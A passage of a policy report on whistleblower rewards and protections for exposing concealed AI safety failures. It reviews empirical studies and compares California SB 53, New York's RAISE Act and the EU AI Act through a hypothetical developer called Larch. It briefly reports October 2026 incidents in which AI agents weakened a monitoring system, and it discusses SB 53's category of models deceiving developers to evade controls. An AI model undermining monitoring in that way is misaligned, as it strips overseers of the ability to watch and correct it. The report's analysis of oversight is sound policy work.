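These savings are much larger than a typical lawsuit would produce, because Leder-Luis chose the most valuable successful cases with available data. A lawsuit against one small clinic might change nothing elsewhere. The study also measured the effect of the lawsuits, not of the rewards alone. The two are hard to separate, since few employees would pay for years of litigation without a share of the proceeds. But the government's lawyers joined some of the cases, and if they had prosecuted as vigorously without a paid whistleblower, they might have deterred other hospitals just as well.

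The lawsuits could change the behaviour of hospitals that were never sued. Once some defendants had paid for a particular kind of overbilling, other hospitals could see that the practice was legally risky and stop. A published penalty for omitting bad test results could have a similar effect on AI developers, though it would probably have less effect on a failure unique to one company's model.

### Why people report, and what it costs them

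These studies compare companies or industries, so they reveal little about why individuals decide to speak. Beri and Baker examined that question through 30 cases drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They read interviews and news reports, typically for 90 minutes to three hours per case, and recorded 58 facts about each.

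At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. At least ten had a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. People tend to describe their own motives favourably, so Beri and Baker also considered other people's accounts and the incentives of colleagues who had kept quiet. This reduces the bias but can't remove it, because nobody else knows what a whistleblower was thinking.

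Beri and Baker point to similar results in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, a study of 26 people who had sued under the False Claims Act. The whistleblowers' top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law offered them large rewards.

Rewards may still be needed. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so we can't tell from the sample how many others would have responded to money. Even employees with a strong conscience may stay silent if they would lose too much by reporting. The engineer at Larch would give up $1 million to see the model repaired, but she stays silent if reporting costs her $3 million. For someone like her, a $2 million reward would make up the difference.

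Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unfairly. The figures are ranges because some facts were missing. About half suffered damage to their careers, although the overall effect on their careers was positive for between 17% and 30%. At least four received death threats, including three who worked for private companies. Half of the whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical study reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks or insomnia.

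Dyck and colleagues found even more retaliation in their sample of corporate frauds. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure, or had their duties changed significantly. Many later said things like "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". These are the employees' own allegations, which their employers might have disputed.

Other things besides retaliation discouraged people. At least 12 of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 14 had faced social pressure. A reward can't do much about that doubt if the authority ignores most tips, because in the formula above, an employee who thinks p is close to zero won't respond even to a very large award.

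### What 30 cases can and cannot support

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They want the office to pay at least as large a share of the penalty as the SEC does, and possibly more because AI employees may have lucrative careers to lose. The penalty should exceed what the company gains by breaking the law. The reward should be smaller than the penalty, since otherwise a company could profit by arranging for an employee to report it. If the reward were 120% of a $100 million fine, for example, Larch and one of its engineers could share a $20 million profit.

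For people who face threats of violence, they recommend witness protection as well as a ban on retaliation. People could report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform, and the office would need computer security good enough to keep names secret. It would also need more staff than the SEC's programme, which critics say has only 30 to 50 employees for tens of thousands of tips a year.

The advice is sensible, but the 30 cases support some parts of it better than others. They provide direct evidence that retaliation is common and that people worry about being ignored. The case for rewards depends more on economic theory, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record, as Beri and Baker largely acknowledge.

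The sample also consists of well-known people whose reports succeeded. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so a list of famous ones will leave most of them out. Only 13% of the people in this sample sought anonymity, whereas 45% of employee whistleblowers in the more systematic sample that Dyck and colleagues used did not identify themselves. The 13% figure is therefore weak evidence that anonymous channels aren't very important.

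The small sample adds further uncertainty. Eight of the 30 (27%) had a financial motive. Even if the sample were representative, the true figure could plausibly be between 14% and 44%.

### Do rewards reveal dangers as well as fraud?

Most of this evidence concerns fraud that cost investors or taxpayers money, and there is little evidence on safety hazards. Six of Beri and Baker's 30 cases involved safety violations, too few to analyse separately.

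Findings about fraud may not carry over to safety. When a company overbills the government, the loss can be measured and the law bases the penalty on it, so a whistleblower can estimate her reward. A hidden danger, like the weakness in Larch's model, may not have hurt anyone yet, so the penalty depends on how seriously a regulator takes harm that might happen. An employee may also find it harder to tell whether a risky decision broke the law than whether a hospital billed for treatment it never gave.

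Some of the Medicare lawsuits did affect patients' health. One group of lawsuits accused hospitals of admitting patients overnight for kyphoplasty, an operation on fractured bones in the spine, when they could have gone home the same day. Leder-Luis used the records of about 16 million patients to predict who would benefit from the operation. After the lawsuits, patients likely to be harmed by it were 7% less likely to have it, and those likely to benefit were 7% more likely. David Howard and Ian McCarthy, whom Leder-Luis cites, found that enforcement of the False Claims Act reduced the overuse of implanted heart devices. Patients may have benefited in both cases, but the government could recover money only because the hospitals had submitted false bills.

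A few American schemes reward reports about the danger itself. Under a law against pollution from ships, a court can give up to half of the fine to the people whose information led to the conviction. In a typical case, a ship's engineers pump oily waste into the sea through a hidden pipe and falsify the record book that inspectors check in port. This is close to what happened at Larch, because the inspectors see a tidy record that only a few crew members know is false. Crew members have exposed many such cases. But the prosecutions can't show how many ships still pollute undetected, or how many crew members would have reported without a reward.

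The closest parallel to a hidden failure at an AI developer comes from the car-safety scheme. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that the company's recall of some cars had not gone far enough to address a defect that could make engines seize up or catch fire. Hyundai fired him later that year and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2017 Hyundai and its sister company Kia recalled more than a million further cars in the United States.

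In 2020 the two companies agreed to penalties of $210 million over late recalls and inaccurate reports to the regulator. A year later the agency awarded Kim more than $24 million, the maximum 30% but only of the $81 million that the companies had paid in cash. The companies had to spend part of the rest on safety improvements and would owe the remainder only if they broke the agreement. If a regulator made Larch spend its penalty on better testing, the engineer who reported it could likewise receive a much smaller reward, unless the law based her share on that spending too.

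Kim's case shows that a scheme of this kind can pay for information about a dangerous product, even when the whistleblower works abroad, but it doesn't show that the money made him speak. The reward law was less than a year old when he reported, and the agency didn't finish writing the detailed rules until 2024. He waited five years for his award, and in that time Larch, at nine versions a year, would release 45 versions of its model. Paying part of the reward as soon as the regulator confirmed the failure would therefore suit AI better, if the early payment was large enough to matter to someone who had just lost her job.

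## Can rewards and protections produce false, late or harmful reports?

Rewards and job protection can change what employees report, when they report it and to whom. Critics worry that employees will invent or exaggerate failures, go to a regulator before telling their managers, wait for the reward to grow, lose their moral reasons for speaking up, or disclose information that helps attackers.

### False and trivial reports

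An employee who expects to lose her job has a reason to file a report even if nothing is wrong, because the law may then make it risky for her employer to fire her. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested how much this matters, using a laboratory experiment mostly with students at the University of Hamburg.

In each round, four people played an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at the bystander's expense. The employee knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could send the prosecutor a report. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived and chose whether to investigate. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee. About half the employees were less productive than a replacement, so employers had good reason to dismiss them.

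In one version, employers could dismiss any employee. In another, they could not dismiss an employee who had sent a report, even if the report was false.

| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported a real violation | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees who reported a real violation | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who accused an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
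| More productive employees who accused an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Violations that stayed undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection brought out more true reports, as intended, but it brought out even more false ones. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, and more violations went undetected. Employers broke the rule no less often.

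The prosecutors' caution was partly reasonable. They gained 10 points for investigating a true report and lost 20 for investigating a false one, so investigating gained them points on average only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was above two-thirds without protection and below it with protection.

This doesn't explain everything, however. In a further version, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed their report. False accusations by less productive employees fell to 19%, and 76% of reports were true, more than in the version without protection. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how reliable reports are when they know the law protects whistleblowers.

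The experiment probably exaggerates the number of false reports. Participants lost nothing by making a false accusation, while a real employee who made one might damage her reputation and struggle to find another job. The results were also better when employers had no productivity reason to dismiss anyone. In that case, protection reduced rule-breaking by employers with less productive employees from 50% to 32%.

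Rewards could also tempt people to lie. Givati (2016), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, models both this temptation and what whistleblowers personally lose by reporting, and finds that paying whistleblowers is better than employing investigators when the risk of a false report is small. Beri and Baker, citing Givati, explain that the damage comes from false reports that succeed. If a company expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law, it gains less by obeying.

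In the example with twenty informed employees and a $120 million fine, hiding a failure costs Larch about $56 million on average, and disclosing it costs $50 million. If an honest developer also had a 6% chance of paying the fine because of a false report, disclosing would cost about $57 million on average, and Larch would do better to hide the failure.

Givati's later *Of snitches and riches* (2018) concludes that a higher risk of false reports may call for larger rewards rather than smaller ones. One possible reason is that larger rewards help catch more guilty companies, which restores the difference between what guilty and innocent companies expect to pay.

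Evidence from outside the laboratory is more reassuring. According to *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, false reports have not been a major problem in several American reward programmes. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, offered some Afghan school employees money to report absent colleagues and found that their reports were no less accurate than those of unpaid employees. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that OSHA dismissed 56% of the 27,921 whistleblower cases it decided between 2006 and 2016, but an honest complaint can also fail for lack of evidence.

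Trivial reports are a more common nuisance. In 2025, for example, two people sent the SEC about 12,000 tips. A cheap first check limits the cost of handling such reports. If a full audit costs $1 million and the regulator values catching a hidden failure at $5 million, auditing after every report pays only if more than 20% of reports are true. If the regulator could check a report for $20,000 by asking Larch for one test log, the check would be worthwhile even if only one report in 200 were true.

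*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* recommends tougher penalties for fraudulent reports where rewards are large. These penalties should apply only to deliberate lies. Otherwise, an engineer who isn't sure whether leaving out a test result is illegal might keep quiet.

### Reporting to the regulator first

A reward from a regulator could persuade employees to bypass their managers. This would be a loss if the managers wanted to know about the problem. If the two engineers who ran the twelfth set told Larch, it could start a repair the same day, but a regulator might take weeks to read their report.

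Internal reports do seem useful. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied reports that employees of American companies made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

There is little sign that American rewards have stopped most whistleblowers from reporting internally. According to the SEC, about three-quarters of the employees who received awards had first raised the problem inside their companies or believed that their managers already knew. That figure covers only successful whistleblowers, and nobody knows how many of them would have reported internally if the SEC had offered no money. In Beri and Baker's sample, where few people could have earned a reward, half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, but at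 least 83% made their last report to an outsider.

The size of a reward may matter more than whether one exists. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), internal reporting becomes more likely as the outside reward grows, then less likely, and eventually stops. It may rise at first because managers take a warning more seriously from an employee who could collect a reward by reporting outside the company. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* explains that an employee who stops her employer from breaking the law gives up the reward for reporting the crime. She may still prefer to prevent the crime if the reward is modest, but not if it is very large.

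A scheme can also reward people for reporting internally first. If an employee contacts the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats her as having come forward on the date of her internal report. Larch would release two or three new versions of its model in that time, so an AI regulator would need a shorter period. The regulator also shouldn't make internal reporting compulsory, because when the vice-president is hiding the result, an internal report mainly warns her that someone might talk.

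### Waiting for a larger reward

If the penalty grows while a company conceals a failure, so does the whistleblower's reward. Suppose the fine for hiding the twelfth set is $60 million and rises by $10 million a month. An engineer entitled to 20% would get $12 million for reporting now or $14 million for reporting next month.

But she gets nothing if someone else exposes the failure first. Waiting a month is worth it only if the chance of that happening during the month is below about 14%. If 19 other people know and each has a 2% chance of reporting that month, the chance that at least one does is 32%, so she does better financially by reporting now. If only two others know, the chance is 4%, and she does better by waiting. She therefore has the most reason to wait when few others know, which is also when her report is most valuable.

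There is little direct evidence on whether people delay reporting to get a reward. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but most had no reward to wait for. Iwasaki, quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *international criticism of whistleblower rewards shown to be unsubstantiated*, argues that people who care about others should report internally at once to prevent further harm, even if they might lose a reward. That is plausible for most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, who had moral motives, but an employee interested mainly in money might wait.

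The SEC can reduce an award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably. An AI regulator could instead base her award on the fine the company would have owed on the day she learned of the failure. She would then gain nothing by waiting, while the company would still pay more for every month of concealment.

### Money and moral motives

An offer of money might put off people who would have reported because it was right. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested this in a laboratory in *Motivating Whistleblowers*. Participants playing managers could break the law to benefit themselves and their employees at the expense of participants playing the public. An employee could report her manager, who then automatically paid a penalty. In some versions reporting cost the employee money, and in others a reward left her better off. Sometimes members of the public could also send her a smiling or frowning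 face.

Butler and colleagues found that rewards made employees significantly more likely to report and didn't substantially weaken their other motives for reporting. They recommend paying whistleblowers, and shielding them from publicity when the public can't easily see the harm. The weakness in Larch's model is such a case because nobody has yet used it in an attack.

In Fiorin's field experiment, however, payment reduced reporting when reports could lead to punishment. Fiorin asked 2,040 employees at 151 Afghan schools about their colleagues' attendance. Among those told that absent colleagues might be punished, 15.2% reported an absence without payment, but only about 10% did with payment. Among those guaranteed that the government would never see their answers, payment raised reporting from 6.4% to about 12%.

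The employees therefore had no general objection to payment, but they seem to have objected to taking money for harming a colleague. In a later survey, 42% thought it was wrong to report an absence when there was no reward, and 69% thought it was wrong when there was one.

In 2010, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel similarly found that offering money can sometimes reduce reporting. They asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct described in written scenarios, and compared the effects of rewards, protection, a legal duty to report and penalties for silence. However, employees responding to a scenario don't risk their careers, so they may underestimate how much they would want compensation. A 2023 review by Niklas Wallmeier, which Beri and Baker cite, describes the experimental evidence on whether rewards displace other motives for reporting as conflicting.

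The Afghan results may not apply to AI developers. Many of the schools were in small, close communities, and the reports concerned teachers who missed work. Larch's engineer would be reporting an executive whose decision could endanger strangers, so she might have fewer scruples about payment. But she would also be reducing the value of shares held by her colleagues, some of whom may be her friends. A regulator could reduce the risk that payment deters reports by letting people decline the money or give it to charity. Rewards seem likely to attract more reports than they deter when reporting would end someone's career, but small payments might not.

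### Information that could help an attacker

A report about a dangerous model can cause harm. The log of the twelfth set contains 31 conversations in which Larch's model helped with attacks on industrial control systems. If the engineer gave the log to a newspaper and part of it became public, readers could learn how to get the same help.

People leak sensitive material without any offer of payment. Beri and Baker's sample includes Chelsea Manning, who sent American military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who sent a classified document to The Intercept. A scheme like the SEC's might make such leaks less likely, because it pays people for information they give to the authority.

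The reward could still encourage an employee to copy more than the regulator needs, since better evidence makes a successful case more likely. To avoid this, the regulator could tell employees to describe the failure and say where the company keeps the evidence, which the regulator would then use its own powers to collect. The engineer would have to give only the date, the type of test and the name of the file. The regulator would also need strong computer security, because spies and criminals would want its reports about several developers' models.

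A ban on taking any documents would make concealment safer for Larch, because it could delete the log before the regulator arrived. The engineer could instead take a copy of the results table, which shows that the test took place but not how to repeat it.

### The British regulators' case against rewards

In 2014 Parliament asked Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, what they thought of paying whistleblowers. They strongly opposed it, saying there was no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also argued that American schemes benefited only the few people whose information led to a fine, and that a British scheme would be costly to run and could undermine companies' internal reporting channels.

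Butler and colleagues call the first claim incorrect and refer readers to a reply by Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo. In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that official critics have made claims about rewards that lack evidence or contradict it. Spagnolo also co-wrote *Motivating Whistleblowers* with Butler, so the two papers are not independent assessments. But Dyck and colleagues had already found that employees exposed a much larger share of fraud in health care, where rewards were common, than elsewhere. The regulators could fairly have said that the evidence was limited, but not that there was none.

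Most whistleblowers get no money, as the SEC's record of awards and denials shows. This is a good argument for protecting whistleblowers whether or not they win an award, but it isn't a strong argument against awards.

Protections can also be too weak to reassure whistleblowers. In 2018 the same two regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes, points out in a policy brief that this was a small fraction of his pay that year, and argues that whistleblowers may need rewards as well. A larger fine might also have reassured them.

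### When an investigation gives the informant away

A regulator can promise to keep a whistleblower's name secret, but the company may guess it from what the regulator does next. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies this problem with a model of a regulator, a possible wrongdoer and a witness.

Suppose the regulator investigates whenever it receives a report, and only then. The vice-president can then warn the engineers that she will punish them if an investigation begins. If the threat keeps them quiet, there is no investigation and she never has to carry it out, so she loses nothing by making it.

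If the regulator also investigates some cases that nobody has reported, an investigation no longer proves that someone talked. To keep her threat credible, the vice-president would sometimes have to punish engineers who had said nothing, and could lose valuable staff. The engineers also gain less from silence because an investigation might happen anyway. The regulator can make an investigation even less revealing by ignoring some reports.

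In the table's invented example, there is a 20% chance that someone reports Larch's failure. One of the engineers would give up $1 million to see the model repaired, and the vice-president threatens her with $3 million of harm if an investigation begins. The reward is what the regulator would have to pay her, if it investigates her report, to make reporting worthwhile.

| Reported cases investigated | Other cases investigated | Chance that an investigation followed a report | Reward needed |
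|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 100% | $2 million |
| All | A quarter | 50% | $1.5 million |
| Half | A quarter | 33% | $1 million |

In the first row, the reward has to cover the $2 million difference between the harm to her and the value she places on the repair. In the second, she has a one-in-four chance of losing that $2 million even if she keeps quiet. Silence therefore costs her $0.5 million on average, so a $1.5 million reward is enough. With the payoffs in one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's own examples, the best policy is to investigate half of the reported cases and about 5% of the others.

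To protect informants this way, the regulator in the second and third rows investigates a quarter of the cases without a report, many of which would involve developers that are hiding nothing. In the third row, it also ignores half of the reports, which would be hard to defend if one of those ignored concerned a model that helps people attack power stations. Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that governments may prefer to follow up every report and add random investigations. This seems the better choice for AI, and the random audits that help a regulator check developers with good reputations would also give informants some protection.

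Choosing cases at random protects informants less when few people know about a failure. If twenty employees know and a report is certain to have prompted the investigation, each has a 5% chance of being the informant. At Larch, only three people besides the vice-president know. Even if the regulator ignored reports and chose cases at random, there would be a 20% chance that one of the three had reported, or almost 7% each. The vice-president might also punish all three.

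The regulator also has to make random audits and investigations prompted by tips look the same. If inspectors ask for every test log in a random audit but go straight to the twelfth set after a tip, the vice-president will know that someone reported the problem. Asking for every log each time would take longer, and the model would stay in use while the inspectors read them.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel give one real example from Britain, where until 2004 the panel that reviewed company accounts investigated only when it received a credible complaint. It then began choosing companies itself, and complaints rose from about four a year to about fifty. Auditors may have felt safer complaining about their clients once an investigation no longer proved that someone had complained. But Europe was changing its accounting standards at the same time, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel treat the example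 as only a suggestive anecdote.

### Telling fewer people

Larch could respond to a reward scheme by telling fewer employees about bad results. This would lower the chance of detection and make any employee who reported them easier to identify. Employees who knew would also have fewer rivals for the reward, and so more reason to delay reporting.

Economic theory predicts that companies will limit what employees know after a reward scheme begins, but none of the experiments or field studies described here measured whether they do. OpenAI's former exit agreements show that a developer may try to control what departing staff say, which is different from limiting what they know. Even a clear fall in the number of informed employees would be hard to interpret, because developers also restrict access to protect their models from spies and thieves.

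A regulator with access to the developer's records could compare how many people received good test results, and how many received bad ones, before and after the scheme began. Tighter security should reduce both numbers, while an attempt to avoid whistleblowers would mainly reduce the number who received bad results.

The regulator could also require Larch to send any result that breaches a published limit to at least, say, ten named people, including board members and safety staff outside the team that ran the test, and to record who opened it. The vice-president could then no longer rely on three people's silence, but each extra recipient could leak the method. Larch could reduce that risk by sending most recipients only the score and a description of the danger, and letting a few specialists see the conversations.

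## What do current laws and company rules provide?

Laws on frontier AI do not yet include most of the remedies discussed so far. California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to report certain incidents, but none pays employees who reveal hidden failures. The table compares their main rules as of December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
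|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar thresholds | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | No regular audit, though a voluntary code calls for outside evaluators |
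| Power to inspect | None in SB 53, but the attorney general can issue subpoenas | A new office at the state's financial regulator oversees developers | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
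| Workers protected | Safety staff under SB 53; all employees under general labour law | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers' staff and job applicants |
| Reports protected | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53; under general labour law, breaches of any law | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to the public | Breaches of the AI Act |
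| Reward | None | None | None |

Older laws provide some of the protection for workers. New York relies on its general labour law, and the EU relies on a 2019 directive that has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office also runs an online channel for anonymous reports. Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as similar to California's.

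### What SB 53 would make Larch disclose

California lets developers write many of their own obligations. The enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

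A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

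Larch's failed test might not qualify. In the twelfth set, testers asked the model to help them break into industrial control systems, so a human would be directing the attack. An attack the model carried out by itself could count, but helping a human attacker probably wouldn't, even if the attacker shut down many power stations.

The vice-president could still have broken the law by removing the row. If Larch's promised 2% limit is part of its framework, exceeding it is a violation, and a report that lists only the eleven good results could be a misleading statement about compliance. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but that exception would hardly help someone who had deleted the contrary evidence.

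However, SB 53 sets no minimum tests, so a developer can lower its risk of breaking a promise by promising less. Next year Larch could replace the 2% limit with a promise to take long conversations into account. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders would at least notice.

The law also does little to preserve the evidence. A developer that redacts a published document must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. That rule doesn't cover the twelfth row, which the vice-president didn't redact because the published report never contained it. SB 53 also has no general requirement that developers keep their test logs.

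Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting developers to manage risks while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. So far, the state relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter Larch's offices, demand the logs or test the model. The attorney general can investigate under other laws, as he did in October 2026 when he served OpenAI with a subpoena. An investigator could subpoena the twelfth set, but would first need a reason to ask for it.

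### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, resulting either from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or from the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

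Most of the failures that became public in 2026 probably don't meet these definitions. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack on Hugging Face or the Medicare breach. If the Medicare breach had counted, the 15 days would have run out by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency. The October incidents, in which OpenAI's agents weakened a monitoring system, come closer to the fourth definition. But the developer would have to decide whether its agents had used deception or misunderstood their instructions, and a developer that wanted to stay quiet could choose the second explanation.

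The deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the law doesn't define "discover". Larch might say it discovered an incident when an engineer saw an alert, or only when a committee had finished investigating. Under the second reading, a slower investigation would give Larch more time to report.

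Even a prompt report might not reach the public. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. This secrecy is defensible because it makes honest reporting less risky and keeps dangerous details from attackers. But it also prevents journalists who learn of an incident from checking whether the developer reported it.

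### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a breach of any law or regulation, either to the government or inside the company. The Institute for Law and AI considers this the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers. But it doesn't cover reports of serious risks that break no law or regulation, so employees who report them may have no protection.

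*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example similar to Larch's. A company finds that its new model can plan cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. It releases the model with safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold, writing before SB 53 passed, thought it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. SB 53 has since banned some misleading statements, but an employee who reported only the danger might still be unprotected, because the damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold.

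An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law risks losing her job and being sued for damages over trade secrets. According to the Institute for Law and AI, a 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected breach of law.

Broad protection could shield a disgruntled employee who takes technical secrets to a competitor. Lawmakers can limit this risk by protecting only reports to officials or managers. Illinois's general whistleblower law already protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's labour law has a similar test. Larch's engineer could apply this test more easily than California's test, since she knows what the model did in the twelfth set but may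 not know which statute it breaks.

The gap is probably narrower in Europe. The EU directive covers only breaches of the rules, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger will often be a breach in itself.

### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53 partly closes the gap in California law by protecting staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. But it protects only "covered employees", which it defines as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

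In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that this leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address such incidents. At Larch, the engineers who ran the twelfth set would probably qualify, but a product manager who noticed that the report had shrunk from twelve rows to eleven probably wouldn't.

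The definition matters less when the developer has broken the law. SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact, according to FindLaw's copy of the Labor Code, so the product manager would still be protected if she reported a breach of SB 53 itself, but not if she reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law. Luskin's criticism is strongest for contractors and auditors, who may have neither kind of protection because they aren't employees.

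Defining protection by job title also gives the developer some influence over who has it. Mondaq's guide advises companies to identify their covered employees so they can send them the required notice of their rights. A cautious company might list everyone, but another might leave people off, and someone who never received a notice could easily conclude that she had no rights. A court could later rule that she was covered, but she has to decide whether to speak up without knowing that.

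Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Larch can't enforce a contract that prevents this. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It may withhold a report from an officer or director accused in it, but it doesn't have to. If Larch's vice-president is an officer, she could see a complaint about herself.

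If an employee covered by SB 53 sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. She can recover her lawyers' fees and ask for a court order while the case continues. Luskin notes that the statute doesn't mention compensatory or punitive damages, and expects further litigation over what an employee can recover, so an engineer who would lose $3 million in future earnings can't rely on the law to replace them.

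### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

In September 2026 California adopted two laws on AI auditing, but they don't require developers to undergo audits, as the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests. The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly rules out such a requirement, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls his own law a voluntary framework.

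SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The state will set criteria for their expertise and independence, and can suspend or remove those that fall short. AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A separate test of what a model can do might not count as such an audit.

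Under the California framework described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. They can't evaluate their own earlier work, or assign an audit to someone who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. Every report must describe the audit's limits, so an auditor who saw only the results Larch selected would have to disclose that limitation.

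Companies may still pay the state-approved organisations that assess them, if the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the findings. The second condition would stop the crudest abuse, paying for a particular result, but Larch could still hire a friendlier auditor next year. In Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own auditors, false reports were widespread.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A developer that hid a failure from its auditor might then use the clean report in its defence. A court could reject that defence if it learned of the concealment, but if it didn't, the audit would make hiding the failure less risky for the developer.

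### What California may do next

Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials and outside experts to propose stronger rules after the summer's attacks. He presented their recommendations on 18 November, according to Random Lengths News. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main ones. Developers would have to undergo independent testing, and the state would license the auditors and consider assigning them to companies. The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and more kinds of incident would have to be reported. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

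Having the state assign auditors would address a problem that METR's Rif Saurous described to a California Senate hearing. He said auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the work continues. An auditor whose next assignment came from the state would have less to lose by asking for a missing test. Auditors would also have to give regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

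Another proposal would let officials order a developer to shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court afterwards. This power could save lives, but it might also discourage honest reports, because a developer that disclosed a serious failure would risk a shutdown as well as a delay. The recommendations reduce this deterrent by requiring officials to use the least restrictive measure that works and to lift the order once the danger has passed. The state could also promise milder treatment to developers that report a failure before anyone else finds it.

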